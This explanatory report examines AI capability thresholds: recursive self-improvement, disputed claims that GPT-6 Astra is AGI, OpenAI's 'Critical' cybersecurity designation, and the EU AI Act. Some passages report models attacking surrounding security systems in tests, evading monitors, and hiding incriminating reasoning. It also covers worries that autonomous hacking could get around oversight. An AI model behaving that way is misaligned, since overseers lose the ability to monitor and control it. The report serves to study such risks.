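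People also had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A success rate that includes tasks where people intervened will overstate what the intern can do alone. For example, if it succeeded at 70% of tasks of this length, it would have completed fewer than 35% without intervention. These tasks are also shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition.

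The claim is mainly about what the system can do, and much less about its autonomy. It includes no estimate of how much faster OpenAI's models are improving, so it doesn't show that OpenAI has passed anything like Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that goal is a better indication of how far it thinks the intern is from doing research independently.

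The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two formal thresholds for AI self-improvement, separate from the cybersecurity domain in which GPT-6 Astra reached "Critical". A model is "High" if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. "Critical" means fully automated AI research, shown by either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

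The second route resembles Anthropic's test but requires a fivefold speed-up, so a company could be well past Anthropic's threshold without reaching OpenAI's "Critical" level by that route. The "High" level is much closer to the intern claim, though an intern that handles short tasks under supervision is not obviously equivalent to a mid-career engineer. OpenAI's name for the system doesn't determine its level, which depends on the system's effect on researchers. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, so these levels may not last.

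Google has changed its level too. In its May 2024 framework, the first research level covered a significant acceleration of AI research, such as a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress. By February 2025, the example had become a doubling of overall AI progress compared with 2020 to 2024. A separate level covered a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Separating acceleration from automation seems sensible because AI can greatly speed up a team without being able to replace it. Some automation can also come without much acceleration, as Google found with Gemini 4 Argon.

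### How much human involvement is allowed

"Recursive self-improvement" is often used for all of this, but sources disagree about whether people can still take part. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes an AI system designing and creating a better one, which creates a better one still, and so on. The Indian Express adds that this must happen without any human intervention. By contrast, *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) only requires a system to contribute to improving the mechanisms behind its future capabilities.

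Anthropic in late 2026 clearly meets the loosest of these definitions but not the strictest. Its models help build their successors, but people remain in control and, by McCandlish's account, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. News reports could therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun at Anthropic, and each could be correct by its own definition.

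*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which improvements from one cycle increase the capacity for further improvement. People can be part of the loop, and no single program has to rewrite itself. But greater participation by AI does not by itself show that such a loop exists. If Claude writes more code every month but each new model is no better at speeding up research than the last, the work is being automated but the improvement is not recursive. The paper reserves "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for cases where AI does much of the work with limited human direction, and it recommends that anyone making that claim specify how much people are involved and where.

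Autonomy in AI research is a matter of degree on a September 2026 scale from Duan and colleagues, researchers in China. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) summarises its five levels, which run from carrying out improvements to improving the process of improvement itself. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* says people lead development at the lower levels, while systems at higher levels increasingly find their own weaknesses and decide how to address them. Kayla Blomquist, a researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the handover is gradual, so there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans.

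A gradual scale avoids arguments about whether one leftover human task disqualifies a system, but it combines what the system improves with how much people help. A system might revise its own method of improvement, which belongs near the top of the scale, while a person approves every change, which seems closer to the bottom. Live Science describes an experiment in which a system called A-Evolve-Training modestly improved a language model over four rounds and used its results to change how it ran later experiments. A single level hides the fact that this was fairly advanced work done on a small scale.

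*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) defines four levels based only on the evidence for improvement. At the first level, a system adapts within one task and then resets. At the second, it keeps what it has gained. At the third, it passes on changes to its own learning process. At the fourth, a controlled comparison shows that the changed process learns better than the old one. Human involvement is described separately, so a highly autonomous system in a simulation does not outrank a supervised robot merely because it works alone.

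The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, began work on recursive self-improvement in August 2026 with the Future of Life Institute and a grant of $875,000. It aims to develop governance frameworks and control mechanisms for self-improving systems (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson asks how to distinguish it from routine AI development and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Under this framing, the safeguards depend on more than the model's abilities. A model that suggests experiments to a researcher would be in a different configuration from the same model with permission to start training runs.

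### Acting too late, or counting faster coding

Critics of demanding thresholds worry that a company will confirm a crossing too late to respond well. If a threshold requires a speed-up to last six months, the company must wait at least that long to confirm it. If the rate of progress has doubled, the models will improve during that wait by as much as they used to in a year.

Measurement error lengthens the delay. METR's 95% interval for the speed-up on Anthropic's index runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A company that waited until the whole interval was above two would need a central estimate well above two, or much better data. Ruling out a doubling with the same confidence would require the whole interval to be below two. The actual interval includes two, so the outcome depends on what the company does when it cannot tell whether a doubling has occurred.

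Mowshowitz thinks the situation is urgent. He argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and he sees no clear bottleneck. METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in that finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. It does see a substantial risk that further gains in capability will accelerate progress even more.

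Sceptics reply that much of the evidence shows only that programming has become faster. Peter Bentley, a professor at University College London, told Live Science that systems which refine themselves through feedback have existed for decades. He thinks the hard part is the research that leads to a more powerful successor, which also involves better hardware and exhaustive real-world testing. He called the idea of AI producing better and better AI by itself "nonsense".

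Arithmetic supports part of the sceptics' case. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it five times faster, the researcher finishes the same work in 60% of the time, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Even if coding took no time at all, the speed-up could not exceed two times. A commenter on a post by Thomas Kwa of METR, about what Anthropic's code output implies for research speed, described a similar limit on their own team, which could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

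The same arithmetic can also be used against the sceptics. Another commenter on Kwa's post reasoned that if the other half of the work were a strict bottleneck, and nobody wrote code that went to waste, total code output could at most double. A company whose code output rose much more than that would have to conclude that its other work had also become faster, that coding had taken up more time than it thought, or that much of the new code was of little use. Kwa notes that some of his METR colleagues disagree with his modelling assumptions and conclusion.

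METR's assessment is the best evidence against the view that only coding has become faster, because it measures how quickly the finished models improve. Faster coding alone would not necessarily change that rate. But METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, partly because benchmarks favour tasks with easily checked answers, which is also where AI assistance works best. It is less sure how far the speed-up extends to broader and less well-specified work. The sceptics could therefore be largely right about research judgement and still wrong to dismiss the acceleration, since rapid progress on checkable tasks such as hacking would be dangerous on its own.

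If Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, as METR thought plausible, the company's announcement on 10 November came nearly four months late. At twice the old pace of progress, the models would have improved in that time about as much as they used to in eight months. The delay probably did little harm this time, because METR saw little catastrophic risk in the July models. But that depended on the models still being limited in other ways, which the research threshold does not measure.

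## Claims that artificial general intelligence has arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means an AI system as capable as a person in all areas. It has no agreed definition, whereas Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a number. In September 2026, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia announced three days apart that AGI had arrived, both referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

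### Three conditions in OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI defines AGI in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system has to meet three conditions at once under this definition. It has to be highly autonomous, outperform humans, and do so at most economically valuable work. A program that trades shares by itself, faster and better than any trader, fails the third condition. A chatbot that gave better advice than professionals in most fields, but needed a person to ask every question and act on every answer, would fail the first.

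The Charter does not specify how autonomous a "highly autonomous" system must be, or whether "humans" means average workers or experts. What counts as "most" work also depends on how work is measured. Suppose an economy has 60 care workers who earn $30,000 a year and 40 programmers who earn $90,000. A system that outperforms people only at programming covers 40% of the workers but two-thirds of the pay, so it meets the condition by pay but not by number of workers. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward.

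OpenAI has also used looser wording. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems" where the Charter has "highly autonomous systems". *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither autonomy nor work. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restates the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define the term.

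### What OpenAI and Nvidia claimed

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it had in an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

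OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, makes the narrower claim that the model "saturates" the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with a score of 99.9%. Nvidia's Jensen Huang credited Astra with achieving AGI after training on Nvidia's chips, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. None of these statements goes through the Charter's conditions to argue that Astra meets them.

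Some coverage made the claim sound firmer than it was. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported, citing the Washington Post, that Brockman had told reporters Astra qualifies as AGI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, though he also thought it was "sort of" here.

### One model, two scores

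ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, guess the goal, work out how the game behaves and plan a way to finish it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve all of them. It also tested Astra with two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses, and published both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

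In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 62.7% for about $26,000. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. With it, Astra scored 99.9% for about $19,000. It still scored 96.7% there with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the Standard harness.

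The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score. In July, before Astra came out, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for the two extra settings, describing a game in which no frontier model got past the first level under the official harness, while Sol solved all six levels with the settings on. According to The Next Web, Nvidia later built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, so a near-perfect score may not be unique to Astra.

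62.7% is clearly the right number for comparing models. But the higher score is a better measure of whether something is AGI than the critics acknowledge. The Charter is about systems, any developer can switch on the same features, and nobody would disqualify a person for remembering their recent thoughts. However, ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness. If that is right, doing so is a necessary condition for AGI, and Astra has not met it.

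ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It repeated this in September, adding that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite endings, which most of life lacks.

### Which of the Charter's conditions the games test

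The games test autonomy only to a limited extent. Astra had to find its own goals, which most benchmarks don't require, but it did so inside a game that an evaluator had started and where failure could have no serious consequences.

Astra's results on the ARC Prize levels bear more directly on outperforming humans. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed them. ARC Prize had not selected its participants for skill at puzzles. Astra therefore beat ordinary people at something new to them, whereas an employer would compare it with someone trained for the job.

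The games provide almost no evidence about economically valuable work. ARC Prize designed them to need only the most basic knowledge, so a good score doesn't show that a system can draft a contract or run a payroll. OpenAI's launch post has more relevant results, such as 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of its tests of professional work, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use. But the post includes no human scores for comparison, so 41.4% could be better or worse than a competent employee would do.

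Independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis gave mixed results. According to The Next Web, Astra scored about 80 Elo points higher than Sol, the model it replaced, on long knowledge-work tasks, but roughly 80 points lower on a benchmark that weights tasks by economic importance. On the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, an 80-point lead means winning about 61% of head-to-head comparisons. Astra therefore seems to have done worse than Sol on the measure closest to the Charter's third condition.

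Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but this is a weak objection to a claim based on the Charter, which requires superiority at *most* work and so allows for some failures at trivial tasks. It is a much stronger objection to a claim of "generally smarter than humans". Johnson does not think Astra is AGI, because AGI has no stable definition to judge it by. Strictly speaking, that is a reason to withhold judgement, since it counts against a confident "no" as much as a confident "yes".

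### Four tests for a single system

One way to avoid this vagueness is to choose specific tests and require one system to pass all of them. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, did this with four tests that a typical college graduate could pass:

- The system must reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges chatting by text can't tell it from a person.
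- It must score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can use common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to.
- It must match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- It must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

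The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or describe its progress in the game. This requirement rules out four specialist programs placed behind one chat window.

Separate systems have met most of the conditions. Language models tuned for a large Winograd-style test had scored above 90% on it by 2022. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, well above the required level. In a 2025 study at the University of California San Diego, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time after five-minute chats, although the Loebner format may be more demanding. Go-Explore, a game-exploring program, beat Montezuma's Revenge years ago but used more than a billion frames of play, far more than the 21.6 million in 100 hours at 60 frames a second.

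The question can therefore stay open even if every item on the list looks easy. Go-Explore can't talk, and GPT-4's exam result doesn't show that it could play Montezuma's Revenge. The detailed conditions are also hard to meet. A company that trains on much of the public internet can rarely show that its model saw fewer than ten SAT exams, and the Loebner contest has stopped running. Someone also has to choose to test a modern model on a game from 1984. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make success at Montezuma's Revenge plausible, but that game runs in real time, while the ARC-AGI-3 games wait for the player's next move.

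At the end of October 2025, the Metaculus community's estimate for the arrival of "weakly general" AI was 17 October 2027. That date is only partly a forecast of when AI will be weakly general in the ordinary sense, because it also depends on when the question's formal requirements will be documented as met.

### Ten domains added together

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, among them Yoshua Bengio and the AI critic Gary Marcus, proposed defining AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten domains, including mathematics, working memory, vision and speed, from a psychological theory of human abilities and gave each a maximum of 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

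The total is a compensatory score. A system with full marks in nine domains and nothing in long-term memory storage would score 90%, although it could work with a client all day and not remember them the next morning. GPT-5 scored zero in that domain. Hendrycks and his co-authors warned about this case and recommended looking at the whole profile. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, calls their score "non-compensatory in spirit". That is true at 100%, which a system can reach only with full marks in every domain, because each contributes at most 10 points. Below 100%, very different systems can have the same total. One described as "90% of the way to AGI" might have no long-term memory, or it might be slightly weak at everything.

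GPT-5's total of 57% is out of date, and a new total would almost certainly be higher. GPT-5 did poorly at recalling facts without inventing them, but The Next Web reports that the hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's knowledge benchmark fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 95% on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of reasoning puzzles. Astra can also keep notes and search its earlier work when a long coding session exceeds its memory.

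It is less clear that the long-term memory score has risen above zero. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, observes that Astra lost what it had learned in the ARC games when the run ended. Hendrycks and his co-authors also said that a very long working memory can disguise a missing long-term memory, and called such workarounds "capability contortions". The dispute over how to score a model whose software stores notes for it is much the same as the one over the two harnesses.

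### A minimum on every axis

Chojecki proposes numbered levels of autonomous AI, from AAI-0 (fixed scripts) to AAI-4 ("Full AGI"), with minimum scores on several axes. Physical embodiment is optional, so nine axes apply to a software system. The table lists the AAI-4 minimums alongside the scores of a hypothetical system that gets 0.95 on every axis except memory.

| Axis | Minimum for AAI-4 | Invented system |
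|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Generality | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Planning | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Memory and persistence | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Use of tools | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Self-revision | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Coordination | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy of predictions | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Economic throughput | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary average | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The invented system's average is well above that of the minimums, and its geometric mean is also higher. It still fails AAI-4 because its score of 0.30 on one measure is below the required 0.85. Chojecki uses a weighted geometric mean to compare systems but checks the minimums separately before assigning a level.

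Averaging still happens within individual axes, though. The autonomy score, for instance, is the average, across tasks, of the number of actions a system takes without interruption, up to a cap. A system that runs freely on nearly every task could therefore score 0.90 even if it stops almost immediately on the few that matter most to a particular user.

AAI-4 also requires a system to keep improving itself across domains at a set rate, maintain its performance without human repairs when its software environment changes, and find and adopt new tools that demonstrably help. These conditions may well be more than AGI requires. A system that did every job as well as an expert team but never improved would not meet AAI-4, yet most people would readily call it AGI. The minimums are defaults chosen by one author, Chojecki, who illustrates them with synthetic data.

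### Different definitions, different verdicts

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) checks the claim that current generative AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several kinds of definition. Its framework, DAF-AGI, groups definitions by what they count as achieving AGI.

| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim |
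|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | AGI |
| Place in a ranking of capabilities | Not established |
| Profile of human-like mental abilities | Not established |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | Not established |
| Replacing human labour | Undetermined without evidence that it does |
| Nothing (the term is not worth defining) | No yes-or-no answer |

The verdicts use evidence from 2024 and 2025, so they don't cover Astra. The paper is a preprint by a single author, Aguilera Briones, who chose the definitions, did the scoring and acknowledges that nobody else has tested the method. Still, the main result doesn't depend much on the scoring, because a test of how fast a system learns and a count of the jobs it replaces might clearly give different results.

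Astra makes some of these verdicts look outdated. The best entry in the 2025 ARC competition scored 24% on puzzles that people find easy. Astra scored 95% on ARC-AGI-2, which is far higher even allowing for the competition's tighter limits on computing power. The case that AGI has arrived is therefore much stronger than it was if AGI is defined as efficient learning. The Charter defines AGI by labour, and most of the evidence needed to show that AGI has arrived under definitions of that kind is still missing.

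The labels within a single definition can also mislead. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", as Aguilera Briones describes it, put frontier language models at its first level, "Emerging AGI", and reserved "Competent AGI" for a stage that no public system had reached. A journalist could have cited this ranking to report either that AGI had arrived or that it had not.

### The complaint about moving goalposts

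People who think AGI has arrived often say that sceptics keep adding conditions. This is easy to do with a definition that requires several conditions at once, because a system that meets all the existing conditions can be ruled out by adding one it fails. Forrester accuses Marcus of doing this, saying that he helped develop the ten-domain definition and then shifted the debate to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence than AGI.

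Forrester appears to mean a bet that Marcus made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage in December 2024, ten months before the ten-domain definition came out. If so, Marcus did not invent those requirements in response to Astra, though he had two standards available and could choose the harder one. The bet also requires only eight of its ten tasks, so it is less strict than a true conjunction. Marcus gave Huang a simpler reply, saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus does seem willing to credit progress. In the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes him as writing that reports suggest Astra is "a genuine advance".

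The usual remedy is to set the conditions in advance. The Metaculus tests date from 2020, so their author could not have chosen them to exclude Astra. ARC Prize said before any model came close to a perfect score that such a score would not prove AGI, and it can fairly repeat that now. It keeps making harder benchmarks, but each one tests the same definition of AGI.

Forrester also fixed its conditions in advance. In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that acts autonomously towards goals across domains, by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It now declares that AGI is here because Astra meets its first stage, "competent AGI", which requires only that a system act effectively within a specific domain and under close supervision. That stage leaves out two conditions in Forrester's own definition, autonomy and breadth. Forrester published the definition and the stage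 at the same time, so the weaker conditions were not a later change, and the announcement gives the wording of both.

If conditions are fixed early, a test can go out of date before anyone passes it, as the Loebner contest shows. As a compromise, Chojecki would let specialists tighten the minimums over time but would publish the required rate of self-improvement before each audit period begins. Aguilera Briones would also record who wrote a definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it and who may revise it. By that standard, OpenAI's own judgment of Astra against the Charter would need extensive outside checking.

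The scores have to stay fixed too. According to The Next Web, Fortune found that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publication. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. The draft sent to reporters gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum reasoning effort, while the published post gave the higher figure from another setting. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that numbers routinely change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested requiring companies to state what changed whenever they revise one.

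## Thresholds that one criterion can trigger

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The model's release two days later started the argument about AGI. To show that Astra is AGI under its Charter, OpenAI would have to establish three conditions at once, but a model can reach the Critical level in either of two ways, so evidence for one was enough.

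### Two routes to "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a cybersecurity threshold that a model can meet in either of two ways. One is to find and build "zero-day exploits of all severity levels", which take advantage of flaws that a software maker doesn't yet know about. The other is to devise new strategies for cyberattacks and carry them out.

Each route is itself a conjunction:

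| | Exploit route | Attack route |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find flaws and build working exploits | Devise attacks and carry them out |
| Scope | Flaws of all severity levels | The whole attack, from start to finish |
| Novelty | The flaws are unknown | The strategies are new |
| Targets | Many hardened, real-world critical systems | Hardened targets |
| Human role | No intervention | A person supplies only a broad goal |

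A model does not qualify by the exploit route if it finds serious flaws in one hardened system but not in many, or if it needs an expert to turn its findings into working exploits. The two routes are independent, because a model could qualify by the exploit route without attacking anyone, or by the attack route using publicly known flaws, provided the strategy was new.

Short summaries tend to omit these conditions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* describes the exploit route as independently discovering unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems. This description omits building a working exploit, covering all severity levels and succeeding on many systems, so a much weaker model might meet the shortened version.

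Both cybersecurity routes require a model to work largely alone, but only one of the two routes to the Critical level for biology does. A model reaches that level if it can complete the whole production of a biological threat without human intervention, or if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A model with no autonomy could therefore reach the Critical level by the second route.

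### From "cannot rule out" to a designation

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached this view the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, which it called preliminary.

To rule out a disjunctive threshold, an evaluator has to rule out every route to it, here by finding at least one missing condition in each. "Cannot rule out" therefore means that at least one route remained possible, not that Astra had completed either. OpenAI still tightened security around the model, paused internal work on it that didn't meet the new requirements and began monitoring all use of it as an agent. The company had taken a similar approach in June 2025, when its models were nearing the lower "High" level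 for biology.

Some of the coverage dropped the distinction within about a day. On 8 August, Park (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Astra at ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, reported that internal evaluations had found that Astra "crossed into" Critical capabilities. Help Net Security correctly reported that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. OpenAI had made no such finding on the day Park's article appeared, although its position 24 days later matched Park's account.

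OpenAI announced the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and gave evidence for it. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that involves building exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws while taking it. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits.

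All of this concerns the exploit route, and even there the published evidence doesn't cover every condition. The benchmark of known flaws tests only building exploits, not finding flaws. A browser and an operating system are important targets, but it isn't clear that two count as "many". OpenAI writes in its summary that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step", which would allow occasional human intervention, while the framework's definition allows none. OpenAI also leaves out "all severity levels" in the summary. The designation may well be right, since OpenAI based it on the whole investigation and has good reasons not to publish every exploit, but readers of the announcement can't check each condition.

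Astra's good behaviour in tests did not affect its level, because the Critical level covers only means and the tests gave evidence about what METR calls motive. OpenAI gave models very hard tasks modelled on the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This evidence is also limited. A week after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

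### What the designation changed

When a model is Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The main pauses came before OpenAI designated Astra Critical. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) for the latest models OpenAI meant to release, and a hold on its largest planned training run. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face attack and the preliminary finding on Astra. It restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical. When it announced the designation, it also said that it considered the safeguards already good enough for release.

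The uncertain finding prompted most of the response, and much of that response was already in place when the firm finding arrived. That is roughly how a precautionary trigger should work. But someone who had read only the framework, and expected "Critical" to stop a model, would have misjudged what happened next. OpenAI described the protections it had added to Astra, not a general standard that any Critical model would have to meet.

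The safeguards covered more risks than the evidence had established. They had to stop malicious users from building exploits and carrying out complete attacks, and to contain Astra if it took unauthorised actions itself. This seems sensible, since a model that has completed the exploit route may be close to completing the attack route, and waiting for proof would defeat the purpose of the safeguards. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses.

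### Five criteria for tracking a risk

Before any of its levels can apply, OpenAI has to decide that a type of risk deserves levels at all. OpenAI makes a capability a "Tracked Category" if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm.
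- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could have brought about the outcome at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm immediately, or nothing feasible could put it right.

A capability has to meet all five criteria to be tracked. The framework's "if" makes the criteria jointly sufficient, and each is necessary because capabilities that "do not meet the above criteria" can only become "Research Categories". As with the statute in *Pulsifer*, "do not meet the above criteria" could mean failing at least one criterion or failing all five, but the second reading would make little sense here. OpenAI currently tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

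This strict test applies before the lenient one. A model can reach a cybersecurity level by either of two routes, but a danger outside the tracked categories has no High or Critical level. The measurability criterion is the most awkward of the five, because it concerns the state of testing rather than the danger. A risk can be plausible, severe, new and irreversible and still go untracked because nobody has a good test for it. OpenAI has a practical reason for the rule, since a threshold that nobody can measure would be hard to enforce. Untracked risks are not necessarily neglected, because the research categories also have some planned responses.

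In 2025, OpenAI split its old "Model Autonomy" category into three and kept only self-improvement as a tracked category. It made long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of harmful actions without human direction, a research category. Under the framework, this ability triggers a required report on safeguards against misalignment only if the model has also reached High or Critical in a tracked category. OpenAI's reasoning is that autonomy is most dangerous in combination with other capabilities. It warns that a model with both strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy could get around the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to manage every other risk.

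### The rewrite and the November proposal

OpenAI promised on 18 August to "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from December 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by the end of November, so the two routes to Critical still stand. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, may indicate the direction of the changes. It arranges protections by stage, with containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

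On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman made the broader proposal that the industry agree on a series of capability thresholds, each of which a developer could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. To judge whether a model has reached a threshold, they favour perplexity, which they call "our closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

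Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next pieces of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives two correct pieces of text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely options. The measure is continuous and hard to dispute once everyone uses the same text and divides it the same way, but it doesn't measure autonomy. Training a model to use tools, or giving it a better scaffold, could make it far more capable of acting alone while barely changing how well it predicts text. That is presumably one reason for including other evaluations.

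The proposal leaves open how to combine its criteria. A model with very low perplexity that does poorly on tests of long tasks would reach a threshold that requires only one strong result, but not one that requires both. OpenAI expects the interpretation of any shared standard to involve "some degree of judgment", which suggests that the criteria would be weighed together. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

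The proposal separates reaching a threshold from being allowed past it. For the first threshold, the authors think permission should depend mainly on monitorability, which is how reliably people can observe what a model is doing and why. They chose it because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. OpenAI had reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to.

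### The EU's presumption and its weighed list

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses both a single numerical threshold and a list of criteria to be weighed to identify general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Providers of these models have extra duties to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

Under Article 51, a model falls into the category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It also qualifies if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

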